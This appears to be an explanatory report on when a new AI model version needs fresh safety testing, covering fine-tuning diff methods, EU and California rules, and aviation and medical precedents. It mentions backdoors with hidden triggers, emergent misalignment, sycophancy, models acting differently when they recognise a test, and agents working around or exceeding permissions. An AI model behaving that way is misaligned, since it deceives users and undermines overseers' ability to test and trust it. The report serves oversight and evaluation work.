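A crosscoder learns one list of features for two models together, so researchers can see which features belong mainly to one of them. Kassem and colleagues found that existing crosscoders struggled with narrow fine-tuning, where a few changes are easily lost among the many features that stay the same. Their version prioritises directions that differ between the models. They tested it on ten small, deliberately altered models with 1 to 9 billion weights, including some with emergent misalignment. It reliably found the directions responsible for the new behaviour, and the team could use those directions to reduce the behaviour. But it performed only as well as simpler methods that use no list of features.

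One of those simpler methods averages the difference in activations over the first few tokens of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that adding this difference to a model's activations makes it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. A language model given these clues could often identify the purpose of the training. This supports the view that narrow training has widespread effects on a model's activations, even on text about other subjects.

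The same researchers found that the traces largely disappeared when they mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, and they suspected that the narrowly fine-tuned models had been overtrained on a single subject. Commercial updates use much more varied data than these experiments did, so their effects may be harder to read.

Other methods don't need activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two versions give to each possible next token, which can shift before the words the model produces change. It detected hidden objectives in difficult cases where an earlier method had failed. Watch the Weights subtracts the old weights from the new ones, finds the directions in which training changed them most, and flags any input that activates those directions unusually strongly.

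*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that Watch the Weights caught up to 100 percent of requests that set off a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1 percent of harmless requests. This is encouraging, because an ordinary test would need thousands of answers to find that kind of behaviour. But the 100 percent figure is the best result on models that researchers had built to contain backdoors. The method that averages activations was tested on narrow fine-tunes without triggers, so its results can't be compared with these.

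Developers can already use these methods to find unexpected differences and see where to test again. To keep an old test result, however, they need evidence that nothing relevant has changed, which requires knowing how large a change the methods could overlook. Experiments on models with one strong, deliberate alteration can't establish this for an update that changes many things slightly.

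## What makes a new AI model version need a fresh assessment today?

Engineers can't yet look inside a language model to confirm that an update left its other behaviour unchanged, so somebody has to decide which updates call for new tests. The FAA decides this for aircraft after the manufacturer makes a proposal, whereas AI developers usually decide for their own models. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have begun to define the events that should prompt a new assessment.

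The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a finished product with a purpose, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Companies can build many products on a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot. Retraining a model once can fall under both sets of rules if the model also runs inside a regulated product.

### High-risk systems

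The EU AI Act's rules on modified products apply to high-risk systems, which either are parts of products that EU safety law already covers or can significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The maker must carry out a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects the system's compliance or purpose. This applies even if the company using the system does not plan to pass it on.

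The European Commission's *Recital 128*, a page of the Act's introductory text, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of such a change and treats the changed product as a new AI system. A fairly modest change can therefore lead to a new assessment of the whole system, whereas an aircraft manufacturer that makes a significant change must re-prove only the affected area. Neither the article nor the recital covers how much of the old evidence the maker may reuse.

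Makers can avoid a new assessment by planning their changes. Under EU rules, changes to a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale are not substantial if the maker determined them in advance, covered them in the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The FDA's change plans for medical devices appear to exclude software that keeps learning by itself, so the FDA would still want to review some changes that the EU would accept in advance.

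These duties are not yet in force. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that they have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

### One third of the original training compute

Many companies fine-tune a model that somebody else developed, and the Commission had to decide when such a company becomes the model's provider, the party legally responsible for it. According to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, by the law firm Freshfields, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models).

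The Commission assumes that a modification is a significant change if it takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. If a company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

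The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the threshold of one third of the original model's training computation as a high one that most fine-tuning will not reach. The threshold is easy to check, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned. If each example was 500 tokens long, that is 3 million tokens. For a model pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, a third would be about 3.3 trillion, more than a million times as many.

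The high threshold is still reasonable, because a shop that adapts a model to answer questions about deliveries shouldn't have to produce the same paperwork as OpenAI. But it also means that a company can substantially change how a model behaves with very little training and have no duty, as a model provider, to test the result.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own modification. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the company must also meet all the duties that come with that risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

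The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick explains in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that anything the developer does to a model after its large pretraining run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. The FAA can require a new type certificate if a manufacturer changes an airplane enough, but under the guidelines, further training by the original developer never makes a model a new one, however extensive it is. The developer has to manage the model's risks throughout its life.

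### When a developer must reassess its own model

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the most detailed triggers for a fresh assessment. The Code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

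Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted that chapter as part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, and it covers only models with systemic risk. They state in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

A developer has to carry out a full assessment before it releases a model. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether they are acceptable, and adds safeguards and starts again if they are not. It then sends a report with its reasoning to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising these models. The developer has to repeat the process if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that reasoning. The Code gives five examples:

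- One of the conditions that the developer listed in its report as invalidating the reasoning has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) have changed materially or soon will, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
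- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the old evaluations were materially inaccurate, or researchers have developed much better ones.

Most of these triggers for a fresh assessment can occur without any change to the model's weights. A new tool, a new group of users or the discovery of a flawed test can each be a reason not to rely on earlier results. The same problem arises with a medical pump when hospitals start sending it home with patients. It is also useful to require the developer to write down what would prove its reasoning wrong before it has a new version to sell.

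A developer that deliberately changes a model has to finish the reassessment before releasing the change. It also has to send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is less than a month away. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or further training.

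In a full assessment, developers can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", but Samwald and colleagues give no method for identifying those parts and no numerical threshold for a "material" change. This gives developers a lot of discretion, and they have a strong incentive to use it. The Code suggests at least 20 business days of evaluation for most risks, so a developer that updates its model every month would be evaluating almost all the time. If it decides that an update is immaterial, it doesn't have to send a new report until the next six-monthly one, and the AI Office may not learn of the decision before then. American device makers have similar discretion when they put a letter in their own files instead of asking the FDA for a new clearance.

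### "Similarly safe or safer"

A developer has fewer duties if it can show that its new model is about as safe as an accepted one, which the Code calls a safe reference model. This comparison is much like the FDA's test for substantial equivalence. The developer makes it separately for each systemic risk. These risks always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. For this purpose a "model" is a single version, so an earlier version of the same model can be the reference.

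A version can be a safe reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. It was on the market before July 2025, when the Commission published the Code. Otherwise, the developer must have completed a full assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for others if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
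3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new version then counts as similarly safe or safer if:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
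3. It has no known differences, for example in capabilities, propensities or safeguards, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The developer also has to leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and missing information.

A developer whose version qualifies for a particular risk still has to evaluate the version and justify the comparison to the AI Office. But it no longer has to have independent outside evaluators test the version for that risk, or give them free access after release. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report. If the version qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the six-monthly updates stop too.

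Suppose a developer trains a smaller and much cheaper version of its best model and wants to claim this status for cyberattack risk. The small version scores lower on every test of hacking skill, so it meets the condition on benchmarks. But those scores don't show that an attacker who could afford ten copies of the large model might run a thousand copies of the small one and try a thousand targets at once. If the developer can foresee this, it may have to treat such an attack as a materially different way of causing harm, even though each copy is less capable.

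### How the comparison could go wrong

The Code avoids some weaknesses of the FDA's system. Unlike a device maker choosing a predicate, a developer can't use a rival's product as a reference without detailed knowledge of it. A recalled device can remain a valid predicate, but if a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on all the duties it had avoided. A serious incident involving the reference model can also be a reason to reassess the models that relied on it.

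Another weakness is that models released before July 2025 can serve as references without a full assessment under the Code, much as medical devices on sale in 1976 could serve as the first predicates. This exemption will probably matter less each year, because most new models will score higher than these old ones, but it could still cover new small models.

Small gains could also add up over several versions if a developer dismisses each one as minor, as small losses can along a chain of predicates. The Code doesn't clearly prevent this, because it's unclear whether a version that skipped outside evaluation counts as having completed the "full" assessment that a reference model needs. If it does, each version could become the reference for the next. The AI Office could settle this by requiring every reference model to have had its own outside evaluation.

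The benchmark condition also depends on how well the benchmarks detect improvements. Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the reference model answers 60 percent correctly on average and the new version 65 percent. If the two models' errors are independent, the new version will still score no higher than the reference about one time in six. A safety margin or a longer test would make this mistake less likely, and so would using several tests, since the new version has to meet the condition on all of them.

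Developers can also report only the differences they know about. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, so it had no measured difference to report. A developer that rarely looks for changes in its model's propensities will find it easier to conclude that there are none. The Code's requirement for open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour is meant to counter this.

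### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 uses a phrase similar to the EU's, but to determine when a developer must publish a transparency report. The duty applies when the developer deploys a new frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced, or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. According to the law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the report includes the release date, intended uses, any restrictions on use, supported languages and kinds of output, and a way for users to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

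Developers must publish the transparency report before or when they release the model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Readers of the report learn what the developer concluded, but they can't judge how much of the evidence is new unless the developer states which version it tested.

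According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This schedule applies whether or not anyone judges a change to be substantial, so the summaries can reflect the combined effect of many small changes.

### Who decides

| Rule | What the company compares | With what | Who decides first |
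|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance and intended purpose | The system as first assessed, with its planned changes | The company changing the system |
| Commission's guideline on modified models | Training compute used for the modification | Training compute of the original model | The company modifying the model |
| Code of Practice, reassessment | Whether the reasons for accepting the risk still hold | The model in the latest report | The developer |
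| Code of Practice, "similarly safe or safer" | Ways of causing harm, benchmark scores and known differences | A reference version that the developer chooses | The developer, which justifies the choice to the AI Office |
| SB 53 | Whether the model is new or substantially modified | An existing frontier model | The developer |

In every row, the company that wants to release the new version makes the first decision. This is hard to avoid because only the developer knows what it changed and when. FAA officials can review a manufacturer's proposal because they have years to consider each airplane, but a developer may release several model versions in one year.

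### GPT-6.2 Astra as a test case

The test results for GPT-6.2 Astra show how hard it can be to apply the conditions for "similarly safe or safer" status, even if OpenAI never claims it for the model.

The new version would come close to meeting the benchmark condition on OpenAI's own biology tests, but Sequitur Research's outside tests suggested that it was more capable than its predecessor. A developer that ran only its own tests could conclude in good faith that the model was no more capable, and would then be allowed to skip the outside evaluations that might have changed its mind.

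The new version is known to be less resistant to jailbreaks than the old one, so the developer would have to argue that any gap remaining after OpenAI's adjustments did not materially increase the risk. That argument would need new evidence, because the old results come from a version with stronger resistance.

Under the Code, the model's greater awareness of being tested could also be a reason to reassess it, even though most of its alignment scores hardly changed.

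Requiring outside evaluators to repeat every test for every version would be unreasonable, since few people are qualified to do the work and the most capable new models need them more. A safeguard that takes less work would be to have an outside evaluator check the claim that the versions are similar, using a small set of tests the developer did not choose. For GPT-6.2, a few biology tests from Sequitur Research would have been enough to put that claim in doubt.

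## Which parts of these precedents fit AI model versions?

Some writers want AI regulation to borrow much more from aviation or medicine than the EU's Code of Practice does, while others think the comparison is a mistake.

### An FAA or an FDA for AI?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares today's most advanced models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and names the FAA as an example to follow. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test each model, and the government could block or reverse a release that failed. He adds that the comparison may stop fitting, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material. *Certified Safe* (2024) also urges governments to consider approving models before release.

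*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) cites DO-178, the aviation software standard, as proof that regulators can set measurable limits on risk, such as one failure in a billion hours for flight control. This support is weaker than it looks because, as Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993, the civil aviation guidance of the time set no numerical limit on software errors. The paper also notes that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under DO-178. But MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, so a count of software failures can leave out both 737 MAX crashes.

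Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, calls the FDA analogy "fundamentally misplaced", arguing that drugs go into people's bodies while models are information products, closer to software or speech. He also contrasts AI development cycles of a few months with the FAA's safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years. Most model versions are more like derivative aircraft than new ones, so the changed-product rule is a fairer comparison. Even under that rule, Boeing needed almost five years to certify the 737 MAX.

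The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that officials would probably use an approval power to punish companies they dislike. It also criticizes the industry's lack of a clear public standard for what makes a model safe. A published rule on which changes need new evidence would leave officials less room for arbitrary decisions, though the FAA's rule depends heavily on judgement.

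Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor, is more cautious than either side. He says that people have applied FDA analogies to AI through "vague metaphors", and wants careful thought about institutions first (Carpenter, 2024). In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) conclude that simplistic approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly, partly because the product is hard to define.

Most of this debate is about whether a government should approve models at all. How much of the evidence about one version still applies to the next is a narrower question, and it matters as much for a voluntary safety case as for a licence. The comparison below is inferred from the three older systems, except where a source is named.

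### Matching the elements

The AI counterpart of a **baseline** is one exact model version, including its weights, system prompt, tools, safeguards and settings. Developers can keep such a version, but their customers often have only a name to identify it. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models from five companies decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The study tested GPT-4.1 under the same version name in September 2025 and a year later. The model gave founders from elite universities an average of 16,950 euros more than others in the first test and 12,966 euros more in the second. The 2025 responses contain no record of which model answered, so the cause is unknown. Google made a more obvious change on 8 October 2026, when it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash while keeping the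 old name in use.

A **change description** would list the new training data, rewards, instructions, tools and safeguards. Developers can write one, but they still have to find out how these changes affected the model's behaviour. Customers get much less information. OpenAI's documentation says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter the same model's output, but Facchini found no dates for these changes. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a company modifying somebody else's model may also know too little about the original to identify the risks it has added.

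Developers can trace the affected area for a new filter or tool, but not for further training. For example, models trained on insecure code also misbehaved when asked unrelated questions.

The concept of **intended use** barely applies to a general chatbot. A medical device's label states its purpose and which patients it is for, while a chatbot's usage policy only forbids some uses. But a company that builds a product for one job, such as answering questions about deliveries, can state an intended use and test for it.

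A model's **operating conditions** include its users, their requests, the tools it can reach, the length of its tasks and how closely people supervise it. Developers log much of this, but they have no agreed way to state limits on it like those on an avionics module's temperature and processor load. They could already write such limits themselves, for example that their evidence covers tasks of up to two hours with no access to live servers.

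**Failure reporting** is at an early stage. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that large developers report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. These include the theft of a model's weights and loss of control that injures someone. Sycophancy would not usually qualify, nor would an agent that exceeded its permissions without hurting anyone. A proven-in-use argument needs a record of these lesser failures too, because they are much more common than critical incidents and give earlier warning. The proposal also wouldn't require developers to identify the version involved.

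The United States mostly lacks an independent decision-maker. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discusses why the executive branch has no clear legal authority to require vetting before release. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary evaluation process and, according to the Cato Institute, states that it should not be read as a licensing regime. In its framework, Anthropic offers several ways for an agency to block or deter unsafe models but acknowledges that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. In the EU, the AI Office supervises developers, but developers still make the first decision about each new version.

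### What carries over

The most useful rule to borrow is the aviation committee's default that an unresolved area counts as affected. For an AI model, the developer would have to retest any old result that nobody can show to be unaffected, or drop the claim based on it. Two papers on AI take much the same position. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that claims about a model's outputs need new evidence after a material change. It accepts that rapid turnover of models may make some uses impractical, but says this "doesn't make evidence about an earlier model applicable by default". *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict their surroundings, separates adapting a system from deciding whether it inherits an earlier safety claim, so a successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe.

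Developers should also keep a fixed reference version, so that small declines can't add up unnoticed. This is more practical for AI than for aircraft, because a developer that keeps the old weights can run both versions on the same tests on the same day. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) recommends a similar comparison for robots that keep learning, because it separates the effects of an update from those of a changing environment. Outsiders depend on the developer to keep the old version available. Facchini first tested four models in 2025. A year later, two had been retired and the platform Facchini used had withdrawn a third. Anthropic has promised to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists.

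Anthropic's framework instead compares a model with earlier models. A developer would publish a new system card, a document describing the model and its tests, if the model was materially more capable in a listed area of risk than any it had deployed before, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. These triggers are reasonable for a model that has become more dangerous in those ways, but a version that had become less honest, with the same capabilities and safeguards, might not need a new card.

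A third lesson, from MCAS, is that engineers need to repeat the hazard analysis, the study of what could go wrong and how badly, whenever a function gains authority. Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns and then extended it to low speeds. Similarly, a model might propose a command that would delete the wrong files once in 10,000 attempts. If a programmer approves each command, the mistake is usually an annoyance. If the developer lets the model run commands by itself, the same error rate leads to lost data, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

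Version records would be easy to improve. Facchini recommends that every response identify the version that produced it, and that customers record their own prompts as carefully as they record the model. *Silent Updates* (2026), a paper on what developers disclose after release, examines whether outsiders can match a deployed model to a published safety evaluation. A customer who requests a fixed version may still get a system that changes. Anthropic makes the firmest promise on this, according to Facchini, but it excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

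Incident reports need the same version labels. If a customer complained about "Gemini 3.7 Flash" in late October 2026, 3.8 probably caused the fault. Counting incidents by the reported name would make 3.7 look worse than it was and 3.8 look better.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in proposals for keeping a safety case up to date. It reviews 112 studies and argues that fine-tuning, new tools and fresh data invalidate static evidence. It describes work by Cârlan and others that links each claim in a safety case to a live measurement, so that a change in the measurement calls the claim into question. This suits claims that somebody measures, but it would not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because OpenAI had no measurement of it. The paper overstates the contrast with aviation when it describes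 aircraft software as frozen after certification. Manufacturers do revise it. The difference is that they have to show again that the changed software complies.

### What does not carry over

Much of the saving in aviation comes from reusing evidence about parts of the aircraft that a change doesn't affect. Training can alter any of a model's answers, so even after a small update, a developer can't assume that most behaviour is unaffected and reuse the earlier evidence for it.

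Open-ended use also rules out the reuse of trial data that *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) describes. When two successive versions of a medical model make the same prediction about a patient, the data on that patient from the first version's trial can also help to evaluate the second. In three case studies, successive versions agreed on 46 to 65 percent of cases, so a new trial could be considerably smaller.

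That method works because the model makes one simple prediction per patient, whereas an agent makes hundreds of choices in a single task. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyses a research task in which the main agent used its tools 554 times. If two versions made the same choice 99 percent of the time, independently at each step, they would match throughout such a task only about once in 260 attempts, so there would be almost no old runs to reuse.

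Improvement can also make the old record obsolete. An airline that buys a more efficient airplane still flies passengers between airports, though perhaps on longer routes. When a model gets better, people give it harder and longer tasks, connect it to more of their systems and check its work less. Ariane 5 had a similar problem when it flew a faster path than the rocket its software came from, but its engineers knew the new path before launch, while a developer finds out what people do with a better model mainly after releasing it.

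Failure-free use is statistical evidence of reliability only if future inputs resemble past ones. Jailbreakers, however, search for inputs that make a model fail and share the ones that work. A failure that ordinary users would trigger once in a million requests can become common within a day of someone posting online how to cause it. Aircraft designers also have to consider attackers, but passengers rarely try to make an aircraft fail.

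Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so even a repeated evaluation may not predict how it behaves in use.

### If tests are cheap, why reuse old results?

A developer might argue that it doesn't need these precedents because it would be simpler to repeat every test for every version. Boeing reported nearly 1,000 test flights for the MAX 10, whereas a developer can put thousands of questions to a new model overnight.

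Developers should rerun automated question sets on each new model version by default, because arguing that an old score still applies would often take more work than getting a new one. This default doesn't work for expert testing, long tasks or records of use.

Long tasks are expensive, though money is not the main obstacle for a large company. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test with 20 long programming tasks, a single attempt at one task can cost hundreds of dollars, and five attempts at every task can cost tens of thousands. By the formula for failure-free records, a developer needs 300 clean runs to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent misbehaves in fewer than one run in 100. If each run costs $300, the total is $90,000. To show a rate below one run in 1,000, the developer needs 3,000 clean runs, which would cost $900,000.

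Someone then has to find out what the agent did. The research task that Pilditch and colleagues analysed produced 13 million tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks. Reviewers therefore use other models to label the transcripts, but people still have to check the labels because they can be wrong. According to Pilditch and colleagues, expert time can't grow as fast as the volume of transcripts and the pace of releases.

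People are sometimes part of the test as well. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which surveyed trials on difficult real-world tasks, found that human intervention often determines whether a run succeeds. A developer comparing two versions then has to make sure both received the same help, which is hard when the versions get stuck in different places.

Spending more money cannot make a record of use accumulate faster. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1. The EU's Code suggests 20 business days of evaluation for most risks, which would take up more than half the working days in between. With hundreds of millions of users, some faults appear quickly, as GPT-4o's sycophancy did. But if a model writes insecure code, attackers may not find the weakness for months, and by then the developer may have replaced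 the model.

Repeating a simple test can also miss a fault that now shows up in a different measurement. When Facchini compared two DeepSeek models released about a year apart, the older one gave funded founders from elite universities 30,435 euros more than other funded founders, and the newer one gave them 9,403 euros more. An auditor who measured only amounts would have seen a large improvement, but the gap between elite-university founders and other founders in how often they received any funding grew from 7 percentage points to 33.

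So developers need to reuse evidence mainly where it is slow to produce, which is also where it is hardest to show that a change had no effect. They can save some time without reusing results. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* notes that evaluators can often keep the task definitions, reference answers and scoring procedures from one version to the next. Similarly, a biology trial takes less time to repeat if the laboratory, protocol and contracts already exist. The paper also notes that the amount of retesting should depend on the stakes, how well anyone understands the change and how broad the claim is.

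### An invented point release

Suppose a company sells Model 4.0 as a programming assistant that edits files and runs programs in an isolated workspace. For Model 4.1, it does no new pretraining. It adds reinforcement learning on programming tasks that last several hours, and lets the model connect to customers' servers and send email. The safety case for 4.0 contains four claims, which the company sorts by the aviation committee's four-category method:

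| Claim about 4.0 | Old evidence | Category for 4.1 | New work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stays within its permissions | 300 clean test tasks of about 20 minutes each | Directly affected | Repeat with long tasks and the new connections |
| A separate filter stops 99 percent of requests for malware | 10,000 short requests | Indirectly affected | Test the same filter on long tasks and email |
| The model gives novices no substantial help with biological weapons | Question sets and a trial with outside biologists | Undetermined | Compare both versions, then decide about a new trial |
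| The pretraining data excluded a list of hazardous virology papers | A search of the data | Unaffected | None |

The claim about permissions needs the most work, because training on long tasks may have taught the model to work around missing permissions. If the company thinks there is an even chance that this training made the old record irrelevant, the record can guarantee at most 50 percent confidence in the claim. The same reasoning gave the shutdown unit its 90 percent ceiling.

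The old pass mark may be wrong too. In the isolated workspace, an unauthorised action could spoil a copy of a customer's files, but on a live server it could take a hospital's booking system offline. The company should repeat its hazard analysis before it decides how many clean runs it needs, and might find that misbehaviour in one run in 100 is no longer acceptable. Requiring a person to approve every command on a live server would keep the model's authority closer to what it was in 4.0. But Boeing also relied on people to respond correctly, so the company would need to test whether approvers notice a bad command among hundreds of harmless ones.

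The filter hasn't changed, and if it always gives the same answer to the same text, its results on the 10,000 short requests are still valid evidence about short requests. They don't cover a user who spreads a piece of malware over forty harmless-looking steps, something the longer tasks make easier.

The biology claim is the hardest to classify. The new training contained no biology, and access to servers and email seems irrelevant, but a model that works persistently for hours might also help a novice persistently. The company can run the question sets on both versions in a day, but matching scores would not be enough to call the claim unaffected, as the conflicting biology results for GPT-6.2 showed. A better check would be to have outside biologists spend a few days trying to get extended help from each version. If the result is still unclear, the company has to treat the claim as affected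 and repeat the full trial.

Only the search of the pretraining data still fully applies, because it covers what went into the model and the company has not pretrained the model again. That search only partly supports the biology claim, and the company still has to search the new reinforcement learning data.

If the release is six weeks away, the full biology trial may not finish in time. The company could postpone 4.1, or release it with the safeguards it would use if the model had failed the trial, and relax them only if the trial shows that the old claim still holds.
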